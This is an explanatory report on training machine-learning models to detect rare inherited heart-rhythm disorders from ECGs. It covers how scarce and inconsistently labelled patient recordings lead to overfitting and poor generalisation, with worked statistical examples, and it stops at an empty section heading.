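# Small datasets in machine learning for rare heart-rhythm disorders: effects on robustness and generalisation, and the proposed remedies

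## Heart-rhythm disorders and how a model learns to recognise them

A small group of inherited disorders disturbs the electrical signals that make the heart beat. People with such a disorder may feel well for years and then collapse with a dangerously fast rhythm, sometimes before anyone suspected a problem. The signs often appear on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap and painless recording of the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin. Researchers have therefore tried to train machine-learning models to detect these signs. Machine learning fits a computer program to examples instead of relying on hand-written rules, and it usually needs many examples. Few exist for these disorders, and a model fitted to a handful of patients at one hospital may do badly with patients elsewhere.

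Cardiologists call the study of the heart's electrical activity electrophysiology. Other specialists use the same word for electrical recordings of the brain, muscles or retina.

### The electrocardiogram

Each heartbeat starts as an electrical impulse in the upper chambers of the heart, the atria, and spreads to the lower chambers, the ventricles, which pump the blood out. Ten electrodes on the limbs and chest pick up the resulting voltage changes, and the ECG machine combines them into 12 views called leads. Six of these (I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF) come from the limb electrodes. The other six, V1 to V6, come from electrodes placed across the chest from the right of the breastbone to the left side. V1 to V3 lie closest to the right ventricle and show signs of two of the disorders described below.

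In the trace of a normal beat, a small bump called the P wave appears as the atria activate, then a tall, narrow spike called the QRS complex as the ventricles activate, then a broader hump called the T wave as the ventricles recharge. The ST segment runs from the end of the QRS complex (the J point) to the start of the T wave, and in most healthy people it lies close to the baseline. The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, so it measures roughly how long the ventricles take to activate and recharge. It shortens when the heart speeds up, so doctors correct it for heart rate. The most familiar correction, Bazett's formula, divides the QT interval by the square root of the time between beats in seconds. At 75 beats a minute that time is 0.8 seconds, so a measured QT of 400 milliseconds becomes a corrected QT, or QTc, of about 447 milliseconds.

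The standard hospital ECG is a ten-second recording of a patient lying still. It remains the most common input for diagnostic models because hospital archives hold many of these recordings along with written diagnoses, as Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz explain in *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The features that matter can be very small. A two-millimetre rise on standard ECG paper represents 0.2 millivolts. Breathing also makes the baseline drift, which can imitate a shifted ST segment, so software usually filters the signal before a model receives it.

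### Four rare disorders

Brugada syndrome makes people prone to ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering of the ventricles that stops the heart from pumping and mostly strikes during sleep. Its sign is the "type 1" pattern in ECG lead V1 or V2, where the ST segment starts at least two millimetres above the baseline, slopes down in a coved shape and runs into an inverted T wave. Moore, Roston and colleagues estimate in *Updates on inherited arrhythmia syndromes* (2025) that about 1 person in 2,000 has the syndrome. The review *Brugada syndrome risk scores* (2026) gives a compatible range of 0.3 to 0.7 per 1,000 worldwide, with higher rates in Southeast Asia.

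The pattern also comes and goes. Fever can bring it out, and so can drugs that block the heart's sodium channels, which doctors sometimes give as a test. According to *Contemporary Perspectives on J-Wave Syndromes* (2026), an international consensus statement by Nademanee, Wilde and colleagues, only a pattern that appears spontaneously settles the diagnosis. A drug-induced one needs supporting evidence, such as a cardiac arrest or an affected relative. This caution is needed because the drug test produces the pattern in 2 to 4% of healthy people, according to the European Society of Cardiology's *2022 ESC Guidelines for the management of patients with ventricular arrhythmias*, by Zeppenfeld, Tfelt-Hansen and colleagues. That is at least forty times the prevalence of the syndrome itself.

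In long QT syndrome the ventricles recharge too slowly after each beat, which makes them prone to a fast, twisting rhythm that can cause fainting or death. It affects about 1 person in 2,500. Zeppenfeld and colleagues recommend the diagnosis when the QTc reaches 480 milliseconds on repeated ECGs, when a score combining ECG, symptoms and family history is high enough, or when a genetic test finds a disease-causing mutation, whatever the QT interval. Some patients diagnosed by genetic test have concealed long QT syndrome, in which the resting ECG looks normal, and this makes them an awkward group for anyone building a model. Without treatment, 13% of people with the syndrome suffer a cardiac arrest or sudden death before the age of 40, according to the review *QT interval prolongation*.

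Catecholaminergic polymorphic ventricular tachycardia (CPVT) is rarer, at about 1 in 10,000. Adrenaline and related hormones trigger dangerous rhythms during exercise or strong emotion, usually starting in the first decade of life. Most patients have a normal resting ECG, so doctors look for CPVT with an exercise test. The disorder is easy to miss, and a missed case can be fatal. *Catecholaminergic polymorphic ventricular tachycardia with diagnostic difficulty differentiating seizures from syncope* (Akiba, Shimada and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-year-old girl whose doctors first diagnosed epilepsy after she repeatedly lost consciousness. A false diagnosis of CPVT can also harm patients, because people with the disorder must give up competitive sport and strenuous exercise and usually take beta-blockers, drugs that blunt the effect of adrenaline.

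Unlike the other three disorders, arrhythmogenic cardiomyopathy visibly damages the heart muscle. Fat and scar tissue gradually replace the muscle, most often in the right ventricle, and the scarred areas cause fast rhythms. Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 5,000 people have the right-sided form. The ECG typically shows inverted T waves in the right chest leads and a slow end to the QRS complex, but diagnosis also uses heart imaging, genetics and family history. Among patients whose first sign is ventricular fibrillation or sudden death, the median age is 23, according to Zeppenfeld and colleagues. Exercise makes these events more likely.

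For all four disorders, the worst outcome of a missed diagnosis is a sudden death that treatment might have prevented. The worst outcome of a false diagnosis is often an unneeded implantable defibrillator, a device that detects a dangerous rhythm and stops it with an electric shock. These devices save lives after a cardiac arrest, but they can also break, become infected or fire by mistake. *Implantable cardioverter-defibrillator explantation for overdiagnosed or overtreated congenital long QT syndrome* (Gaba, Bos and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 1,227 patients referred to the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, with possible long QT syndrome. Of the 557 who turned out not to have it, 13 had a defibrillator. Surgeons removed the device from 12 patients in the whole group, some with the syndrome and some without. Five of the 12 had received inappropriate shocks, including one who had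 received 54, and nine had had a malfunction. None had a cardiac event after removal, over an average follow-up of five and a half years. A specialist clinic attracts doubtful cases, so these proportions do not apply to ordinary practice. Even without a device, a mistaken diagnosis can lead to lifelong drugs and a ban from sport (American College of Cardiology, *Phenotypes of Overdiagnosed Long QT Syndrome*, 2023).

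Not everyone correctly diagnosed with Brugada syndrome needs an implanted defibrillator. In recent large cohorts, people with the syndrome who had never had symptoms developed dangerous rhythms at a rate of only about 0.2% a year, according to *Brugada syndrome risk scores*. Among those who have survived a cardiac arrest, Zeppenfeld and colleagues report that 48% have ventricular fibrillation again within ten years. A doctor therefore still has to assess the patient's risk after a model flags a Brugada pattern.

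### From recording to score

Most diagnostic models for the ECG are trained by supervised learning. Researchers collect recordings, label each one (for example, "Brugada syndrome" or "not Brugada syndrome"), and fit a program that reproduces the labels from the recordings. The program is usually a neural network, which carries out simple arithmetic steps in layers. Cipollone, Pierucci and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology*, describe a network with an input layer that takes in the raw trace, hidden layers that transform it, and an output layer that gives the result. Every connection between layers has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one value influences the next. A network may have millions of weights, and training means finding good values for them.

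A ten-second recording from 12 leads, at the common rate of 250 measurements a second per lead, contains 30,000 numbers. Researchers most often use convolutional networks to recognise rhythm disorders in such recordings. The first layer of the network slides short filters along the trace, and each filter responds strongly wherever the trace matches a particular local shape, such as a steep rise or a slow downward slope. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. The last layer turns these patterns into a single score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that the recording looks more like those of patients with the disorder.

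At first the weights are random and the scores are useless. The training program computes an error, or loss, from each score and the correct label. If p is the score, the usual loss is −ln(p) for a true case and −ln(1 − p) for a non-case. A true case with a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and one with a score of 0.2 gives 1.61, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The program then uses calculus to find whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over batches of recordings, passing through the whole collection many times, until the scores stop improving.

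The network learns from the recordings which features to use, without being given definitions of features such as the ST segment. This is the great attraction of the method, since the network may find signs that cardiologists have never described. It also causes much of the trouble with small datasets, because the network can learn to use any feature of the recordings that lowers the loss, whether or not it is related to the heart.

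Researchers turn a model's score into a decision by choosing a threshold and flagging every patient whose score exceeds it. The choice depends on whether missed cases or false alarms matter more, so a screening programme that must not miss cases would set a lower threshold than a clinic deciding who needs an invasive test.

### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Suppose that a model scores 500 people, 100 of whom have the disorder (the numbers are invented for illustration). At one threshold the results might look like this:

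| | Has the disorder | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the person | 80 | 40 |
| Model does not flag the person | 20 | 360 |
| Total | 100 | 400 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a model flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. A model that flags 80 of 100 cases and 40 of 400 non-cases has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Lowering the threshold, without changing the model's weights, might catch 90 of the 100 cases but raise the false alarms from 40 to 100, which gives a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 75%. Readers therefore learn very little from a paper that reports a high sensitivity without the matching specificity. Doctors and patients mostly want to know the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease, which depends heavily on how rare the disease is among the people tested.

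Because the threshold is adjustable, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. If three cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four non-cases score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the case has the higher score in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With only three cases, changing one score can change the AUC a lot. If the 0.4 had been 0.15, the AUC would have been 8/12, or about 0.67.

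### Which patients to count

All these figures depend on which patients' recordings are used to calculate them. A network with millions of weights can reproduce the labels of its training recordings almost perfectly and still fail on new ones, so researchers divide their data into three parts. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to make choices about the model, such as when to stop training and where to put the threshold. They keep the test set aside until the end and use it to calculate the published result. All of a patient's recordings should go into the same part, or the test set will include patients whose recordings were already used to develop the network.

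Cipollone and colleagues describe a typical large example, a network that the Mayo Clinic trained to find signs of atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm of the atria. Its developers split 649,931 ECGs into 454,789 for training, 64,340 for validation and 130,802 for testing. The network reached an AUC of 0.87, with a sensitivity of 79.0% and a specificity of 79.5%.

That was an internal test, because the test recordings came from the same source as the training data. An external test uses patients from a hospital or study that supplied no training data, so it gives a better idea of how the model would perform if other hospitals adopted it. (Medical papers often call this "external validation", which is unrelated to the validation set.) Scores can fall or rise in external tests. Cipollone and colleagues report one atrial fibrillation model whose AUC fell from 0.79 internally to 0.75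 externally, and another that scored 0.88 to 0.89 on held-back data from American veterans' hospitals and 0.93 at an outside medical centre. Both were trained on very large datasets. External tests are uncommon. In *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, Jia, Zhu and Lv (2026) report that fewer than 15% of published models in research on children's heart rhythms have been tested on independent data from several centres.

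### Too few examples

Models for common findings learn from tens or sometimes hundreds of thousands of recordings, while those for the rare disorders often have a few hundred confirmed cases or fewer. Low prevalence explains much of the gap. A city of a million people would have about 500 residents with Brugada syndrome, 400 with long QT syndrome and 100 with CPVT, and many of them feel well and have no diagnosis. In children's cardiology, Jia and colleagues contrast a network that learned to detect an extra electrical pathway in the heart from over 580,000 ECGs with the "severe data scarcity" in Brugada syndrome and CPVT. They warn that a model trained on so little data may memorise the noise in its recordings instead of learning to recognise the disease.

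## Why usable recordings are few and unlike one another

Low prevalence explains only part of the shortage. For each training example, researchers need a stored, readable ECG from a person with the disorder and good evidence that the label is right. Most people with these disorders have no such recording. Many are undiagnosed, and the rest may have only a paper tracing, an ECG that looked normal on the day, or a diagnosis that specialists would dispute.

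### From the disorder to a stored recording

One hospital unit in Vienna sees nearly all the children in eastern Austria who have an inherited rhythm disorder, so the region's count of these patients is unusually complete. Albinni, Heno and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of paediatric inherited arrhythmogenic diseases under “Real World” conditions*, compared the number of patients under the unit's care at the end of 2024 with the number expected from published prevalence figures for the region's 736,864 children.

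| Disorder | Expected children | Diagnosed children |
|---|---|---|
| Long QT syndrome | 368 | 55 |
| Brugada syndrome | 147–368 | 33 |
| Arrhythmogenic cardiomyopathy (right-sided) | 147–368 | 17 |
| CPVT | 74 | 2 |

Long QT syndrome gives the fairest comparison, because its expected number comes from a screening programme in children. Doctors had found about one affected child in seven. The other expected numbers come mainly from studies of adults. Brugada syndrome usually appears in a person's twenties or thirties, so part of the gap between its expected and diagnosed cases consists of children whose hearts do not yet show the disorder. Diagnosis also depends on luck, since 34 of the 55 children with long QT syndrome were found through an ECG that a doctor had ordered for another reason, such as a check before an operation.

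Adults with Brugada syndrome seem to go undiagnosed about as often. In *Use of Nonrecommended Drugs in Patients With Brugada Syndrome*, Jespersen, Krøll and colleagues (2023) searched Denmark's national registers for everyone first diagnosed between 2006 and 2018, and found 270 people with at least a year of follow-up. If one person in 2,000 has the syndrome, a country of nearly six million would have about 2,900 people with it, so the registers held roughly one in eleven. Even at one in 5,000, the low end of the range Albinni and colleagues used, they held about one in four.

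A diagnosed patient may have no recording that a computer can read. Scrocco, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2024), in *The role for ambulatory electrocardiogram monitoring in the diagnosis and prognostication*, studied 358 patients with Brugada syndrome assessed at a London hospital between 2002 and 2021. They could not inspect 535 of the 1,651 resting ECGs and relied on written descriptions in the medical notes instead. These descriptions were enough for their clinical study, but a neural network that reads ECGs needs the traces.

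Poor signal quality further reduces the number of usable recordings. Srutova, Kremen and Lhotska (2025), in *Electrocardiographic Discrimination of Long QT Syndrome Genotypes*, used one of the largest collections of day-long recordings from people with gene-confirmed long QT syndrome. They kept 322 of 426 recordings after excluding those that were noisy or in which software could not find where each wave began and ended. The losses were uneven across the syndrome's genetic types, which are numbered by the gene involved. Type 1 fell from 246 recordings to 205, type 2 from 145 to 86, and type 3 from 35 to 31. Type 2 often produces low or notched T waves, which software finds hard to measure, so the quality check may have removed some of the most typical type 2 cases.

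Privacy rules can also restrict access to data. Jespersen and colleagues could not publish any count of three or fewer patients from the national registers, and other researchers can obtain the study's data only through Denmark's statistics office.

### Signs that disappear at rest

Cardiologists still debate how the Brugada pattern arises, but a weak flow of sodium into the muscle cells of one part of the right ventricle plays a central role. Fever and sodium-channel blockers bring the pattern out by weakening that flow further. Sleep can also reveal it, as can a burst of activity in the vagus nerve, which slows the heart. Once these influences fade, the same heart may produce a nearly normal trace.

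Only 77 of the 358 London patients showed a spontaneous type 1 pattern when they first came to the hospital. Nearly all the other 281 were diagnosed by a drug test. Over a median follow-up of six years, the pattern appeared spontaneously in 36 of the 281, and in 23 of those it was seen only on a 24-hour portable recording. In the portable recordings that captured it in this group, the pattern lasted a median of 59 minutes, so a ten-second ECG taken at a random moment of such a day would have about a 4% chance of showing it.

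Of the 77 patients who began with a spontaneous pattern, 42 showed it again, and none had it in every tracing. A Mayo Clinic study, *Paroxysmal, Persistent, and Permanent Type-1 Brugada Pattern*, found the pattern to be more stable. It identified 110 patients with a spontaneous pattern at three sites in 30 years, of whom 64 had enough ECGs to follow. The pattern was present in every ECG for 39% of the 64, and in fewer than half of the ECGs for 30%. The two results are hard to reconcile, and neither group is large enough to settle the matter. *Territory-wide cohort study of Brugada syndrome in Hong Kong* cites an earlier finding that falls between the two, in which about one ECG in three was diagnostic and one in three was normal among patients known to have a spontaneous pattern.

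By a rough estimate from the Danish and London figures, about 90 of every 1,000 people with Brugada syndrome would have a diagnosis, and about 20 of those 90 would have a first ECG that showed the pattern without a drug to provoke it. The estimate combines data from two countries and depends on an uncertain prevalence, so only its order of magnitude can be trusted.

The signs of long QT syndrome may be missing from a recording for a different reason. The ventricles recharge through several kinds of potassium channel, and when one kind works poorly the others may make up for it. In type 1 the faulty channel matters most at fast heart rates, so the QT interval can look normal at rest but fail to shorten properly during exercise. Even when the signs appear, general cardiologists may miss them, because most do not routinely see patients with the syndrome (Aufiero, Bleijendaal and colleagues,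 2022, *A deep learning approach identifies new ECG features*).

### What a label stands for

When a diagnostic sign is intermittent, researchers must decide whether an ECG's label describes the patient or the pattern on the recording. If they label the patient, they would mark 281 of the 358 first ECGs in the London group as "Brugada" even though those ECGs don't show the diagnostic pattern. If they label the pattern, the same 281 ECGs become non-cases, although each comes from a person with the syndrome. The training procedure described earlier would push the network's scores for these ECGs in opposite directions, depending on which label the researchers chose.

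Labelling the patient makes sense only if an ECG that doesn't show the disorder's pattern still carries some trace of the disorder. There is evidence that it does. Sahebnasagh and Farjoo (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for Brugada syndrome diagnosis and gene variants interpretation*, describe a network trained on ECGs from 1,188 people tested with the sodium-channel blocker ajmaline. It recognised the Brugada pattern during the infusion with an AUC of 0.945. It also predicted who would develop the pattern from the ECG taken before the infusion, with an AUC of 0.805, which is well above chance but too weak to replace the drug test.

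Each way of confirming a label has its own errors. Specialists often disagree over a Brugada ECG. The Italian project BrAID (Brugada syndrome and Artificial Intelligence applications to Diagnosis) asked four cardiologists trained in electrophysiology to sort 306 ECGs into spontaneous Brugada, suspected Brugada and control, without seeing the patients' histories. *Echo state networks for the recognition of type 1 Brugada syndrome* (Vozzi, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2024) reports that their average agreement was 0.21 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Yet each cardiologist matched the clinical diagnosis in 87 to 89% of cases. Readers that accurate would normally agree far more often, so much of the disagreement may have come from the vague "suspected Brugada" category.

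A drug test settles some doubtful cases, but the European guidelines warn that it also produces the pattern in a few healthy people. Gene tests work well for long QT syndrome. Albinni and colleagues found a causative mutation in 51 of their 55 patients. A negative result does little to rule out Brugada syndrome. Only 14 of 58 Danish patients who had a gene test carried a mutation that laboratories regard as harmful or probably harmful. Some tests also find variants of unknown effect. Albinni and colleagues left out children with such variants, and including them would have raised the unit's total from 112 to 125.

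Labels are easier to get from diagnosis codes in hospital registers. When Jespersen and colleagues checked the charts of 72 patients with the Danish code for Brugada syndrome, they confirmed the diagnosis in 95.8%. The setting was favourable because specialist clinics confirm every Brugada diagnosis in Denmark.

Even a small public dataset can have unclear labels. Costa Cortez and Garcia Iglesias (2026) released *Brugada-HUCA*, a set of ECGs from 363 people at a hospital in Asturias, Spain, and described 76 of them as confirmed Brugada cases, using a yes-or-no label. But the guide in the download package on PhysioNet, an open archive of medical recordings, lists three codes: healthy, confirmed Brugada, and "other/atypical". The package's example program counts the last two as Brugada, which gives the total of 76. An, Li and colleagues, in *Brugada Detection from 12-Lead ECG Using a Multi-Scale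 Hybrid Transformer with Explainability*, give the split as 69 confirmed and 7 atypical, so a researcher who overlooks the third code trains on Brugada cases of which about one in eleven is doubtful. The controls are unclear too, since the documentation calls them healthy in one place and describes all 363 people as having suspected Brugada syndrome in another.

### The datasets researchers have

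Most Brugada datasets hold between about 70 and 200 cases. *AI-ECG classification for Brugada syndrome* (Saleh, Hadadi and colleagues, 2026) uses two of them. One, from Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai, pairs 176 Brugada ECGs with normal ones and with examples of right bundle branch block, a common delay in activating the right ventricle that can look like the Brugada pattern. The other, from Hammersmith Hospital in London, contains 717 recordings from 67 patients.

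For arrhythmogenic cardiomyopathy, *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram for arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy detection* describes a network developed with 90 case ECGs from 77 patients, all with a disease-causing mutation. *Machine learning models enhance detection of arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy* covers 688 patients from a Johns Hopkins registry, but its models learned from 31 clinical, ECG, imaging and genetic variables for each patient. Such models suit a clinic that has already done the tests, but the variables are of little help in training a network to read raw ECG traces.

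Usable recordings are scarcer for CPVT than for any of the other disorders. The Austrian unit had two cases, and *Estimation of Incidence and Prevalence of Pediatric Channelopathies in a Mediterranean Population* also reports two at a single centre. Resting ECGs in CPVT are usually normal, so researchers would need recordings from exercise tests or portable monitors, made as the abnormal rhythm developed.

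Models that predict which patients will have a dangerous rhythm have even fewer cases to learn from. In *A Vision Transformer Model for the Prediction of Fatal Arrhythmic Events* (2025), researchers in Turin started with 210 Brugada patients from a registry covering Piedmont, a good number for this field. Only 62 had suffered a dangerous rhythm or sudden death, and they supplied 94 ECGs. To stop the model from favouring the larger group, the researchers randomly discarded 90 of the 184 ECGs from the other patients. After setting some recordings aside for validation and testing, they had 68 ECGs from each group for training. *Graph Neural Networks for ECG-Based Risk Prediction in Brugada Syndrome*, by Casella, Randazzo and colleagues, used 411 ECGs from 137 patients, and 216 of those ECGs were "event-positive".

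Both groups relied on patients whose events had already happened. Waiting for new events takes much longer. Scrocco and colleagues followed 342 London patients with no earlier cardiac arrest or documented dangerous rhythm for a median of six years and recorded seven events.

| Dataset | People | ECG recordings | Origin | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brugada-HUCA | 69 confirmed Brugada, 7 atypical, 287 controls | 363 | One Spanish hospital | Specialist reading of the ECG |
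| BrAID | 87 spontaneous Brugada, 36 drug-induced, 14 with a negative drug test, 169 controls | 306 | Five Italian centres | Clinical diagnosis and drug test |
| Zhongshan | 176 Brugada, 176 right bundle branch block, 352 normal | 704 | One Chinese hospital | Confirmed syndrome, with an expert check of each ECG |
| Hammersmith | 67 Brugada | 717 | One British hospital | Confirmed syndrome, but no label on each recording |
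| Piedmont registry | 62 Brugada with an event, 148 without | 278 | One Italian region | Type 1 pattern, then dangerous rhythm or sudden death |
| Brugada prognosis set | 137 Brugada | 411 | Turin research group | Event-positive or event-negative |
| Long QT recordings | 205 type 1, 86 type 2, 31 type 3 | 322 | Shared research archive | Gene test |
| Arrhythmogenic cardiomyopathy ECGs | 77 cases, plus controls | 90 from cases | One institution | Diagnostic criteria and gene test |
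| Johns Hopkins registry | 688 | 31 variables per person instead of traces | One registry | Registry diagnosis |
| CPVT in Eastern Austria (patient count, not a training set) | 2 | – | One regional unit | Collapse on exertion, rhythm monitoring and gene test |

The sample sizes in these rows, and in the studies behind them, cannot simply be added together. The two datasets for predicting events both come from Turin and may share patients. Sahebnasagh and Farjoo list four studies that used BrAID recordings between 2021 and 2024, the first with 156 ECGs and the other three with 306 each. Adding these sample sizes would count many of the same people several times.

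### Recordings are not patients

Researchers often report the number of recordings, which can be much larger than the number of patients. Two ECGs from one person share the same heart, chest shape and usually the same hospital equipment, so the second adds less information than an ECG from somebody new. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of fully independent recordings that would carry the same information:

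effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here N is the total number of recordings, m is the number per patient, and r is the correlation between two recordings from the same patient. The divisor is the factor by which repetition increases the variance of an average, since each recording partly repeats the m − 1 others from the same patient, to a degree set by r. The formula gives N if r is 0, when repeated recordings are as good as new patients, and the number of patients if r is 1, when each patient's recordings are exact copies.

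The Hammersmith set has 717 recordings from 67 patients, or about 10.7 each. With r = 0.7, the divisor is 1 + 9.7 × 0.7, or about 7.8, so the 717 recordings are worth about 92 independent ones. Nobody has published a value of r for this set, so 0.7 is only an illustration, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. The effective number is about 123 at r = 0.5 and about 74 at r = 0.9. More recordings from the same people would barely help, because the effective number could never exceed 67 divided by r, which is about 96 when r is 0.7.

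Cutting recordings into heartbeats widens the gap between the number of samples and the number of patients. Saleh and colleagues, who deliberately restricted their training data, had 594 Brugada beats from only 44 patients. Sahebnasagh and Farjoo list a study with 33,420 P waves, all from five-minute recordings of 123 people. If P waves from the same person correlate at r = 0.7, these count as about 175 independent ones, and beats a few seconds apart are probably more alike than that. The most extreme case is a test set in the Piedmont study, where all 30 ECGs with an event came from one person's 24-hour recording. At r = 0.7 they count as about 1.4 independent recordings, and the 90% sensitivity reported for that set was measured on one person.

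The formula assumes the same number of recordings for each patient, and it was derived for estimating averages, not for training neural networks. A network can still learn from repeated recordings to ignore breathing and electrical noise. Repeated recordings are particularly useful in Brugada syndrome if they capture the same heart with and without the pattern, because everything else about the patient stays constant. The Hammersmith recordings include both states, but all of them come from invasive procedures and nobody marked which ones showed the pattern. Brugada-HUCA, BrAID and the Zhongshan set have one ECG per person, so they can't be used to study how the pattern comes and goes.

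### How the recordings differ

The few usable recordings come in different forms. BrAID combined electronic ECGs with scans of paper ones. Its researchers had to digitise the paper traces, smooth them with a filter and convert everything to 500 measurements a second, and then kept a single beat from lead V2. The Piedmont researchers gave their model pictures of the printed ECGs and cropped only the margins. Brugada-HUCA supplies unfiltered signals at 100 measurements a second, the long QT archive uses 200, and Casella and colleagues worked at 1,000.

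These choices affect the information a model receives. Readings taken 100 times a second are 10 milliseconds apart and cannot represent any vibration faster than 50 cycles a second. An and colleagues converted the Brugada-HUCA signals to 500 readings a second, which fills the gaps with estimated values but cannot restore lost detail. A filter that removes slow baseline drift too strongly also distorts the ST segment, where the Brugada sign lies. Many researchers also rescale every trace to a standard height. This removes differences between machines, but it also removes the absolute voltage, on which the definition of the type 1 pattern depends.

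Electrode position matters even more for Brugada syndrome. The standard place for electrodes V1 and V2 is beside the breastbone in the fourth gap between the ribs. Doctors looking for the syndrome often move them up to the third or second gap, nearer the part of the heart that produces its ECG pattern. Of the 102 London ECGs that showed the pattern and were available for review, 35 showed it only in the higher positions. BrAID used the standard positions, so its dataset could include such patients with ECGs that looked negative. In some of the London recordings, the channels named V3 and V4 held V1 and V2 from the third gap, so a program that relied on the names would treat these signals as coming from a different part of the chest.

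Patients also differ between datasets. BrAID mixes spontaneous and drug-induced Brugada syndrome, and its non-cases include 14 people with suspicious ECGs but negative drug tests. Its model classified only 10 of these 14 correctly, compared with 163 of the 169 ordinary controls. Genetic subtypes divide small groups further. Srutova and colleagues had 21 patients with type 3 long QT syndrome left for training after setting aside a test set. In the ECG study of arrhythmogenic cardiomyopathy, 56 of the 77 patients had a mutation in the gene PKP2. In the Austrian unit, only 4 of the 15 children with a causative mutation had it in PKP2.

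Sex and age affect the ECG even in healthy people. Zhang, Zaeri-Amirani and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Enhanced Electrocardiogram Analysis for Age and Sex Classification in Youth*, trained models on 29,408 ECGs from healthy people up to the age of 21. Their best model distinguished males from females with an AUC of about 0.95 from the age of 13, and between 0.66 and 0.82 in younger children. Brugada syndrome is about nine times as common in men, according to *Pathogenesis and Management of Brugada Syndrome*, and the proportion of men varies widely between datasets. Men made up 74% of the London patients with a spontaneous pattern at their first visit and 45% of the others. In the Hammersmith set, just over half the patients were women. A model could therefore learn to use sex as a clue to the diagnosis, and its results could then vary between hospitals.

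Patients also differ in ancestry, and the available recordings reflect this poorly. According to the same review, the prevalence of Brugada syndrome is 0.5 per 1,000 worldwide, 3.7 per 1,000 in South-East Asia and 17.7 per 1,000 in Thailand. About three-quarters of the London patients and 88% of the Mayo Clinic patients were white. Most of the Brugada datasets in the table come from Europe; the Zhongshan set is from China, and none comes from South-East Asia.

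## What training on too few patients does to a model

Some features that lower a network's training loss are linked to the disease only by chance among the patients who supplied the recordings. These chance links mostly average out in a large group, but many remain in a group of a few dozen, and the network learns to use them as signs of the disease.

### Overfitting

Suppose a harmless ECG feature, such as a tiny notch in one lead, occurs in 10% of people whether or not they have Brugada syndrome. About four of 44 Brugada patients should have it, but the chance that eight or more do is roughly 7%, which would make the notch look almost twice as common in the syndrome as it is. A network can respond to thousands of small features. If 1,000 of them are as irrelevant as the notch, about 70 will look like signs of the syndrome by chance, and the network will learn to use them because they lower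 the training loss. Another 44 patients would produce a different set of about 70 misleading features. With 4,400 patients, practically none of the 1,000 would mislead the network this badly.

Training a model on too few patients can lead to overfitting. A related problem is high variance, which means the model changes a lot when researchers retrain it on a different small sample of patients.

Overfitting also makes predictions too extreme. Even after a network scores every training case above every non-case, it can lower the loss by pushing the scores further apart, since the loss on a case is 0.11 at a score of 0.9 and only 0.01 at 0.99. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020) define overfitting by this symptom in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*. An overfitted model gives new people probabilities too close to 1 if their risk is above average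 and too close to 0 if it is below.

The calibration slope measures the problem as the factor by which a model's predicted log-odds would have to be multiplied to match reality. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability divided by one minus the probability.) In a group where half the people have the disease, a model with a slope of 0.5 might give someone a 90% probability (odds of 9 to 1) when the right probability was 75% (odds of 3 to 1).

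Researchers can correct for overfitting by shrinkage, which pulls predictions towards the average, but they have to estimate the right amount of shrinkage from the same small dataset. Riley and colleagues warn that when a model looks excellent by chance, this estimate is usually too low, so shrinkage is least reliable when overfitting is worst.

### How many patients a regression model needs

Logistic regression is the standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from a short list of measurements. It multiplies each measurement by a fitted number, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. An old rule of thumb for such models asks for ten cases per fitted number. Riley and colleagues replaced it with a calculation that starts from the amount of overfitting researchers are willing to accept:

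n = p / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

- n is the number of people needed for training, cases and non-cases together.
- p is the number of predictor parameters, meaning all the numbers the researchers consider fitting, including any they later drop.
- S is the shrinkage factor they aim for. A value of 0.9 means that the model's effects need to shrink by only 10%.
- R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that they expect the model to explain, in a version called Cox–Snell. For yes-or-no outcomes it cannot reach 1. Its ceiling is 0.75 if half the people have the condition and 0.11 if 1% do.

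With p = 20, S = 0.9 and R² = 0.1, the term R²/S is 0.111 and ln(1 − 0.111) is −0.1178. Multiplying this by S − 1, which is −0.1, gives 0.01178. Dividing 20 by 0.01178 gives about 1,698 people. If 30% of them have the condition, the training data contain about 509 cases, or about 25 per parameter, compared with the traditional ten.

The formula accounts for the fact that 20 predictors with no link to the outcome would still improve a model's fit to its training data, by about 20 units on the scale statisticians use to compare models. With 1,698 people and the values above, the whole model should improve the fit by about 200 units. Roughly a tenth of the apparent improvement is therefore noise, so the effects need to shrink by a tenth.

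A stronger signal lowers the required sample size. The systematic review *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* (2023) gives an example with 19 parameters and an R² of 0.356, for which the formula gives 378 people. Riley and colleagues also set other criteria, such as a limit on how much better the model may perform on its training data than on new people. Researchers should use the largest number that any criterion produces, which is 488 in this example.

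The sample-size formula becomes unreliable for highly accurate models. In *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on simulated patients whose true risks they knew, using models with ten predictors. Its sample sizes were about right at moderate AUCs but far too small at 0.90. When the predictors separate cases from non-cases almost perfectly, the fitted coefficients become extreme, much as a network's scores do. A Brugada ECG can be distinctive, and developers of Brugada models usually hope for an AUC well above 0.90, where the formula may suggest too few patients.

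### Why the rule does not carry over to neural networks

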